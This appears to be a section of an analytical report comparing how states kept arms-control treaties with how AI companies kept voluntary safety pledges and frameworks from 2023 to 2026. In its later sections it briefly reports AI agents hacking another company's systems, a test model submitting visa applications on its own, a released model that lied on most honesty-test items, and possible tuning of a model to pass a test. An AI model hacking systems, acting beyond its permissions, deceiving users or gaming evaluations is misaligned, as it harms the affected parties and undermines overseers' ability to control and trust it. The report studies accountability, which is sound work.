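In return, an American-led consortium would build two modern reactors less suited to making weapons. They would cost about $4 billion, and South Korea would pay most of it. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea did not have to resolve the dispute over its plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete, which people took to mean at least five years.

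American critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have done, and that other states would copy it. Supporters replied that the deal did not rely on trust, since inspectors would verify the freeze and the benefits would end if North Korea cheated. Fischer notes that nobody seemed to have a credible alternative.

The freeze lasted eight years. North Korea never completed its two unfinished reactors, which could together have produced about 150 kg of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs. This counts against the screening claim, because a government that had lied in its first declaration then kept a much more demanding promise for eight years while inspectors watched. But it was no more open about its past nuclear activities. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes 17 rounds of technical talks that made no progress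 on the key issues. In 2000 the agency estimated that checking the 1992 declaration would take three to four years, and North Korea would not discuss a plan for doing it.

### Two accounts of the collapse

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted having a program to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied admitting this. The Agreed Framework froze only plutonium facilities, but it also committed North Korea to carrying out a 1991 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment.

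The table shows how far each side had met its main obligations by then.

| Promise | Position in October 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants | Kept, with inspectors present |
| North Korea would carry out the 1991 agreement | Broken, if the American account of enrichment was right |
| North Korea would comply fully with safeguards | Not yet due, but it refused to discuss the preparations |
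| The consortium would build the first reactor by 2003 | Workers had poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| The United States would supply fuel oil | Mostly kept, though deliveries were often late |
| Both would ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations | The United States had lifted many restrictions in 2000, but neither side had an embassy |

On one account, North Korea took the oil while secretly developing a second way to make a bomb, by enriching uranium. Later evidence supports the charge of a secret enrichment program. Pervez Musharraf, then president of Pakistan, wrote in *In the Line of Fire* (2006) that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges, which are used to enrich uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. Neither piece of evidence shows how advanced the program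 was by 2002.

On the other account, the United States failed to deliver first. Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing and were reluctant to fund it, and main construction of the reactors did not begin until February 2000. In January 2002 President George W. Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", which was at odds with moving towards normal relations. But North Korea caused some of the delay. For example, in 1996 South Korea caught a North Korean submarine infiltrating its waters, which delayed the start of work at the reactor site.

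The timing fits both accounts. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun its centrifuge program about two years earlier. When it began, the reactors were clearly going to be late, but Bush had not yet taken office. A secret program would have been an odd way to hurry the Americans along. It makes more sense as insurance, either against the United States breaking its word or against ever having to give up the bomb.

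### From withdrawal to the first test

The consortium suspended oil shipments from December 2002. That month North Korea ended the freeze, cut the agency's seals and ordered the inspectors out. It left the NPT in January 2003. The Security Council expressed "concern" in April but did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

This part of the record best fits the impunity claim. North Korea had recovered 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. It had already lost its oil supplies before leaving the treaty, and leaving brought little further penalty. But American troops were in Baghdad when the Security Council discussed the withdrawal, and North Korea gave fear as its reason. That month its foreign ministry said the Iraq war showed that disarming through inspections invites an attack rather than preventing one.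 A government has an obvious reason to describe its bomb as defensive, but a state that expects an invasion may want a bomb regardless of how others treated its earlier breaches.

No other member withdrew from the treaty in the twenty years after North Korea did, although some had secret nuclear programs.

### How the agency changed its methods

In July 1991 Blix told the Board of Governors that the agency could find secret programs if it had intelligence about where to look, a right to visit those sites at short notice, and the Security Council's support. In North Korea, an early test, the agency got the intelligence and had the legal right, but the Security Council offered little support.

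The agency made sampling and satellite images a normal part of its work, and inspected more often where a country had spread its material across several plants. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states to provide more information and open more places to inspectors. Baute argues that if the agency had had this authority before 1991, it would have prevented most of the secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. But each state decides whether to accept the protocol, and a government planning to cheat has good reason to refuse. The Office of Technology Assessment considered states' reluctance to give up sovereignty the most fundamental limit on better inspections.

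Stronger inspections make a clean record more informative. The Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq, and by March 2003 they had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, though he wanted more time to finish the work. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own search found nothing to contradict him. His report was far better evidence than a clean report on Iraq in 1990, which had proved very little. American and British leaders still discounted the 2003 report, partly because Iraq had fooled inspectors before.

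## Russia's breach of the INF Treaty while it kept New START

From about 2008 Russia tested, and later deployed, a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. For most of that time it complied with New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. A change of leadership complicates the German and Soviet cases, but Vladimir Putin led Russia throughout this one, as president or prime minister. The United States was the other main party to both treaties. Russia's different records on the two treaties suggest that reliability is not a fixed trait of a government.

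### A ban that outlived its inspectors

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Inspectors could visit sites listed in the treaty at short notice until May 2001. The ban had no end date, so after inspections ended each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

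Russia probably began secretly developing the 9M729 cruise missile by the mid-2000s. In November 2018, Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The INF Treaty let both sides test missiles meant for ships and aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each kind of test could pass as legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

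The table separates what Russia was doing, according to later American accounts, from what American officials disclosed at the time.

| Date | What Russia was doing | What American officials disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Starting flight tests | Nothing |
| Late 2011 | Continuing the test program | Concerns, to members of Congress |
| May 2013 | Continuing the test program | Concerns, to Russia in private |
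| July 2014 | Continuing the test program | A public finding that an unnamed cruise missile broke the treaty |
| December 2016 | Deploying the missile | Nothing officially until March 2017, when a senior general confirmed press reports |
| Late 2018 | Fielding several battalions | How Russia had disguised the tests |

The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Officials began telling members of Congress about the missile roughly a year later.

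Outsiders could make little use of the 2014 finding, which CSIS's *Russian INF Treaty Violations* criticized as "short on specifics". The trade publication Exchange Monitor linked the finding to the R-500, but the State Department later said the violation involved a different missile.

### Denial and withdrawal

Russia denied any violation, and it did not acknowledge the 9M729 missile until an American official, Christopher Ford, named it in November 2017. It then said the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty. Deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said it had flown less than 480 km in a maximum-range test in September 2017. According to Coats, Russia never answered questions about the longer flights from the fixed launcher.

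Russia also accused the United States of cheating. It complained mainly about the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania. American warships fire cruise missiles from the same family of launchers, and Russia said the ones on land could fire them too. It also objected to American armed drones and to the target missiles used in missile defence tests. The United States rejected all three charges.

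In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. American officials refused because looking at a missile on the ground would not show how far it could fly. They insisted that Russia destroy the missile.

In October 2018, Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The Federation of American Scientists notes that sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The test used a version of the Mk-41 launcher, which made Russia's complaint about the system in Romania look less far-fetched, although the Pentagon said that system was different.

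The United States never published its raw evidence, but its NATO allies accepted the finding that Russia had breached the treaty. Ukrainian officials said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 missile at their country, in one case from more than 1,200 km away. If so, Russia's claims about the missile's range were false.

### New START's good years

New START gave each side until February 2018 to get down to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according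 to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

The United States and Russia both met New START's 2018 deadline. In 2020, the year after the INF Treaty collapsed, the State Department found Russia in full compliance with New START. The United States extended New START for five years in February 2021, even though it had left the INF Treaty because it believed Russia was violating it.

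New START's limit on warheads probably constrained Russia more than its limit on missiles and bombers. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700, but 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia is thought to have put fewer warheads on several types of missile than they could carry in order to comply.

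### Breaking the easier promises first

The two governments agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, six months into the war in Ukraine, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection. It said travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States, which American officials denied. In November Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission four days before it was due to start.

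In January 2023 the State Department found for the first time that Russia was violating New START. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the department still thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022. The next month Putin suspended Russia's participation. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and he wanted Britain and France to join future talks. Russia stopped sending the required data but promised to respect the limits on weapons.

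The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, hoping to bring Russia back into compliance, but Russia did not return. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times.

Michaela Dodge, a critic of the treaty, called the reference to a small number "obvious gaslighting" in *Next Steps in Arms Control?* (2025), arguing that the United States could no longer monitor compliance. This overstates the problem. American satellites and other sensors could still track missiles and submarines, though they were worse than inspectors at counting warheads inside a missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* argues instead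 that Russia used the suspension as leverage over Ukraine but kept to the limits. The State Department's findings support this, apart from the possible small excess.

Russia stopped sending New START notifications and attending the treaty's meetings, though doing both would have taken little effort. It still largely kept to the limits on its most powerful weapons for the three years the treaty had left. Allowing inspections was a bigger demand, since Russia was at war and the inspectors came from a country arming its enemy. Russia's neglect of the simpler procedural duties was a poor guide to how many warheads it would deploy, although campaigners would expect a government that breaks easy promises to break hard ones too.

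### Why Russia treated the treaties differently

Russia wanted missiles like the 9M729, which Coats described as a fairly cheap way to threaten military and economic targets across Europe without using up long-range weapons. Russia also resented the INF Treaty. In February 2007 Putin complained that it bound only Russia and the United States while other countries, including North Korea, Iran and Pakistan, had such missiles. By contrast, New START applied to the two countries with by far the largest arsenals, and Russia had planned its new long-range forces around the treaty's limits.

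Fear of retaliation probably mattered too. If Russia had openly exceeded New START's limits, the United States could have put stored warheads back on its missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400–500 warheads to its submarines within many months, and up to 400 to its land-based missiles over a longer period. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200–300 to its submarines. Both countries could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers. Russia could not count on staying ahead in a race to add warheads, although Rose Gottemoeller, New START's chief American negotiator, has warned that it could sprint ahead.

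Russia faced less threat of retaliation for the 9M729. The United States had destroyed its own ground-launched missiles of this range, and NATO said in 2019 that it did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Coats believed Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the INF Treaty while it quietly built its own force.

Differences in verification may be part of the explanation, because Russia developed the 9M729 after INF inspections had ended and kept New START while inspectors were visiting. But inspections can't have been the only thing keeping Russia within New START's limits, because American inspectors stopped visiting Russian bases in March 2020 and the United States detected no large excess in the following years. Longer INF inspections might have made the INF breach riskier, but it isn't clear that they would have prevented it, since inspectors could visit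 only listed sites.

Russia's conduct therefore depended heavily on the agreement. In 2013, an observer who knew only its New START record would have trusted it too much on the INF Treaty. A year later, someone generalizing from the INF finding might have expected Russia to exceed New START's limits, but it stayed within them for at least a decade, apart from a possible small excess in 2024. Russia was also evading the rules on announcing military exercises in these years, so the INF Treaty was not the only agreement it failed to keep.

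### Did the slow response encourage deployment?

In the three and a half years between the first private American complaint and the deployment of the 9M729, the United States imposed sanctions over Ukraine but no penalty specifically for the violation. Reif reports in *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* that Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, said in June 2015 that the United States would not let Russia gain "a significant military advantage" from cheating.

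Critics wanted a faster and tougher response. The Washington Free Beacon's *Russia Violates Intermediate Nuclear Missile Treaty* faulted the Obama administration for keeping the breach secret. In October 2016, when the press reported that Russia was making more missiles than it needed for tests, two senior Republican congressmen called for economic sanctions and military measures so that Russia "understood the cost of its illegal activity". But the Arms Control Association (2014) had called the breach a "technical violation" and supported Obama's approach.

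Some of the delay had a good reason. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that the administration did not publish conclusive evidence earlier partly because of the two-part test program. American analysts presumably had to establish that the missile in the long flights was the same one that Russia fired from a mobile launcher. Publishing their evidence could also have shown Russia how they knew, which Russian officials kept asking.

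This case fits the impunity claim better than most of the earlier ones. Russia tested a banned missile, faced little more than complaints, and then deployed it. American tolerance can't explain why Russia developed the missile, because development began years before the United States noticed. But Russia could still have stopped before deployment, and if Coats was right that Russia wanted to keep the United States in the treaty, an early American threat to leave might have had some influence.

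In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against organizations involved in making the missile and began research on an American equivalent. A year later Russia had several battalions in the field. This is evidence against the view that a stronger American response would have stopped Russia, but it doesn't show that the same measures would have failed in 2013, because Russia had already paid for the missile's development by the time they were announced. No Russian leader is known to have cited the earlier, mild American response as a reason for deploying the missile.

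### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after it expired, without inspections. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not formally reply. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. That day Trump called for a "new, improved and modernized" treaty instead. Six days later, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

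Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July that the United States was not yet talking about increasing its warheads directly but had confirmed it was ready to bring stored warheads back into use, according to Mamrov's report for Russian state media. Without data exchanges or inspections, each side has to judge the other's restraint mostly from its own intelligence.

Russia's breaches made Americans less willing to sign another agreement. In 2023 leading senators said compliance with New START would be "critical" to their consideration of any future treaty with Moscow, DW reported. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued in February 2026 that Russia had already made New START unworkable by suspending it. But according to RFE/RL, his central argument was that any new agreement must include China, whose arsenal had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads.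 The United States might therefore have let the treaty lapse even if Russia had fully complied. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) blames Trump for not trying to negotiate a successor before the treaty expired.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps to limit their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 5 December Lavrov said that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. He said Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals.

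## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The government set no penalties and appointed nobody to check compliance. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, six companies signed a shorter accord. It also had no penalties, but deadlines were added that December.

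### What the companies promised in 2023

President Joe Biden and his vice president had summoned the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Those four companies signed in July, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

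1. test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and one another
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and all that a thief needs to run it
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognize AI-made audio and images, for example with watermarks
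6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests
7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer

Most of these pledges fit the definition of a low-stakes commitment. None set a level of danger at which a company would have to hold a model back. The pledge to protect model weights was probably the most burdensome, because good security slows down a company's own researchers.

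The promises were also narrow. The July version covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time, such as GPT-4, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could argue that it had few obligations. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Biden's administration promised to "continue to remind" them of their responsibilities. Donald Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the pledges.

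### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

The most thorough check on the pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published in 2025. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two of them independently judged all 480 combinations of company and item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the pledges never explained what a company must do to "protect children".

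The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 items, and Apple came last with four.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 43–45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

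The paper gives an average of 45% for the September group, but the scores it lists average 43%. Different versions of the paper also give overall averages of 52%, 53% or 54%.

Early signatories scored much higher than later ones. Apple signed only five months before the cutoff, but both 2023 groups had more than 15 months to publish documents. The first group had only a little longer than the second, so Wang and colleagues suspect that it scored higher because the pledges better suited its existing business. Inflection's score supports this. It signed in the first group but scored like the second, while the other six early signatories, which had the six highest scores, all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on AI safety practices. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, so its low score may reflect limited capacity more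 than bad faith.

Scores also varied by commitment. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made content, 34% on rewarding outsiders for reporting problems, and 17% on securing model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security, and only Anthropic disclosed a program to detect insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

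### What a missing document proves

A disclosure score measures whether a company has published enough evidence that it did what it promised. A company can fail an item by breaking the promise or by keeping it without publishing enough evidence. Only the pledges' sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish information about their conduct.

The 17% for model weights is therefore weak evidence of broken promises. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they guard their weights, because thieves could use the information. The commitment also made little sense for signatories that mostly don't build models.

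The low score for rewards is more damning, because a reward scheme must be publicly known to attract reports. Eight companies scored zero. Companies that had schemes often limited them. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's scheme left out problems with its models, and that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, pointed out that the pledge's wording was so vague that these schemes arguably complied. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewards, either because its scheme had changed by the end of 2024 or because they applied a looser test.

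Breaches of the sixth commitment are the easiest to see, because a company that doesn't publish the required information has broken it. Even OpenAI missed two of the commitment's seven items, on reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses, although this information takes very little effort to publish.

High scores can also overstate a company's compliance. The eight companies that made no audio or image models automatically received all four points for marking such content, which is as many as Apple earned in total. All 16 got a point for joining a government consortium. Meta earned one for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The researchers ignored press reports, so they could not consider a Washington Post article, cited by Transformer, about OpenAI's tests of the model GPT-4o. The article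 said that OpenAI had rushed the tests into a single week, and it quoted a whistleblower at the company as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. Every company published its models' capabilities, but companies advertise those anyway. The study measures compliance but not what Downs and his colleagues, writing about treaties, called depth, which is how far an agreement moves its parties from what they would have done without it.

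### What happened to the low scorers

No company is known to have faced an official penalty for a low score. The pledges included no penalties, and the administration that obtained them left office months before the paper appeared.

This is a weak example of a tolerated violation. The government never established which low scores were breaches, and it could not have punished a company simply for breaking a voluntary pledge. It more clearly tolerated the gaps in public reporting and the limited reward schemes, which outsiders could see. Several companies published sometimes questionable accounts of how they had kept the pledges. Meta said it had shared information about risks by releasing documents to the public, but Wang and colleagues rejected this claim and counted the releases as public reporting. They praised Anthropic for a web page that listed what it had done on each commitment.

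Government pledges did become more specific in one area. In 2024 the Biden administration obtained commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent. The commitments gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different duties depending on the services they ran. The 2025 scores didn't exist yet, so they can't have caused this improvement.

### A "morally binding" accord

By August 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that more hacks by AI agents were coming to light in the same week that leading AI companies met at the White House to clear up confusion about regulation.

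On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord has four layers:

- technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that stop it from hacking other systems
- staff inside the company with enough power to oversee those controls
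- audits by outsiders
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the company's progress

Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with any misuse of the models. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

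Duball traces this round of safety promises to the Hugging Face hack. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack, and that its executives had pressed for faster testing. The company also faced a class action accusing it of breaking a computer fraud law. The suit could lead to a penalty for the hack itself, regardless of any voluntary pledge.

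Reports differed on whether the accord would lead to law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding, while Duball wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start".

### The first deadlines

In October Trump set up a task force on AI, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An incident at Anthropic prompted its first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

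The September accord contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
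| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

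### Easier to check, but not much harder to keep

The dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 pledges. A company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by December 31, but there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it has "empowered" its trust and safety team. The deadlines do not specify, however, what the auditor must examine or how strict a company's minimum standards must be, so a company could meet every date with a narrow audit and undemanding standards.

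| | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, some of which mostly did not build models | Six large companies |
| Deadlines | None | Five, from December 2026 to January 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody appointed | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board |
| What the public sees | Whatever the company publishes, with a duty to report on its models | A plan for safety controls, with no date for publishing audit findings |
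| Penalty | None | None |

The first steps, setting up a new team and paying an auditor, cost little for companies of this size, and some already had staff doing similar work. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, had already tested their models for all the dangers named in the 2023 pledges. Costs could rise sharply if an auditor found a serious problem just before a profitable release, but none of the five dated commitments requires a company to delay the release in that case.

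Outside audits could reveal much more than a disclosure score, because an auditor may see what a company doesn't publish. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. If the findings stay private, outsiders will know little more about the companies' conduct than they did in 2024.

The 2026 accord partly matches two recommendations by Wang and colleagues, that commitments be precise and that they target the right companies. It does less to meet their third, that the public be able to verify compliance. They had suggested, for example, that companies publish a report on each commitment six months after making it. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the accord was mainly a response to the Hugging Face hack, and no official or company is known to have said that the weak record of the 2023 pledges influenced its design.

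All six signatories except xAI had also signed in 2023, and those five had averaged 71% on the disclosure scores. Microsoft and Amazon, which had scored 73% and 67%, did not join the new accord. Lax enforcement of the first pledges evidently did not stop companies from making more specific ones, but signing a pledge is easier than keeping it, so the signatures are weak evidence that the companies will comply.

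The history also gives little support to Wildeford's hope that pledges will lead to regulation, at least at the federal level. The 2023 signatories promised to keep their commitments until rules on the same issues replaced them. Three years later, the federal government responded to a serious incident with another voluntary pledge.

As of 6 December, no company was known to have hired its auditor under the accord, but the first deadline was still more than three weeks away. Meeting that deadline will be weak evidence of reliability, because even a company that intends to ignore its auditor has good reason to hire one on time. Missing it would be more informative, unless the company had a good excuse, such as a shortage of auditors qualified to examine such models.

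## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks, 2024–2026

In May 2024, ten months after the first White House pledges, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Unlike the White House pledges, these included a promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous. Keeping that promise required almost no sacrifice while models were weak, but much more as they improved.

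### What the companies promised

In the text reproduced by ETO Agora, each company agreed to:

- assess the severe risks of its most capable models, including before release
- set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all, "in the extreme", if no safeguards could keep the risks below them
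- publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025

A large company can write a framework in a few months with a small team, so publishing one was a low-stakes commitment. A company that holds back a model could lose its place at the frontier. The Seoul text includes both promises, so it is useful for testing whether companies that keep the easy one also keep the very hard one.

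Each company chose its own thresholds for the hard promise, though, and nobody had the job of checking whether a model had crossed them. The commitments also covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a company that had fallen behind could argue that it had little to report.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, so they could meet the deadline of 10 February 2025 with little effort. Shortly before the deadline, Google released a new version of its framework and Meta released its first. xAI published only a draft that month, which Gallagher writes consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months late.

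Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that Gallagher writes for, reported that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta had already published a framework, so the group was judging what the documents contained as well as whether they existed.

Four more companies signed after the summit. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped develop the idea of these frameworks. The table is based on its list of companies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

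| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither company was competing to build the most powerful models. Inflection lost most of its staff two months before signing. For some of these companies, a missing framework is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, much like a missing report under the Biological Weapons Convention.

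The commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline, and no signatory is known to have faced an official one. The main consequence was bad publicity.

### xAI's honesty threshold

Once the frameworks existed, critics began to accuse companies of violating them. Gallagher sorts the cases into companies that ignored their rules, evaded them or changed them. A company that releases a model that exceeds its own limit has broken its commitment, but a dispute over what the limit means may only show that the company wrote a bad rule. Changing a framework can also be legitimate, since the Seoul text let companies revise their approaches if they explained why.

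xAI's is the clearest case of a broken rule. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it carries out tasks on its own, as coding models do, and she mentions no exemption for them in the rule.

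xAI had chosen the limit itself and must have been close to releasing the model when it published the rule, so changing circumstances can't explain this breach. It faced no known penalty. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI may have made that model more honest in response to the limit, or it may have tuned the model to pass the test.

### Google's week without a report

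The disputes over Google were mostly about missing or late reports. Google took weeks to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, and *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) describes the first version of the report as light on details.

The second dispute was about what counted as a new model. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

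When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that further tests by Google had confirmed it could release the model safely. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people used it for seven days while Google cited tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

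If she is right, Google's first answer was wrong, and it withheld information that it was about to publish. But the framework promised evaluations, and Google says it did them. The case is therefore stronger evidence that Google was careless about transparency than that it released an untested model. Google again faced no known penalty.

### What OpenAI's rule meant

OpenAI's dispute began when it decided to treat a new model as having reached one of its danger thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model rates as High if it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Before using such a model widely inside the company, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model working against its developers' intentions.

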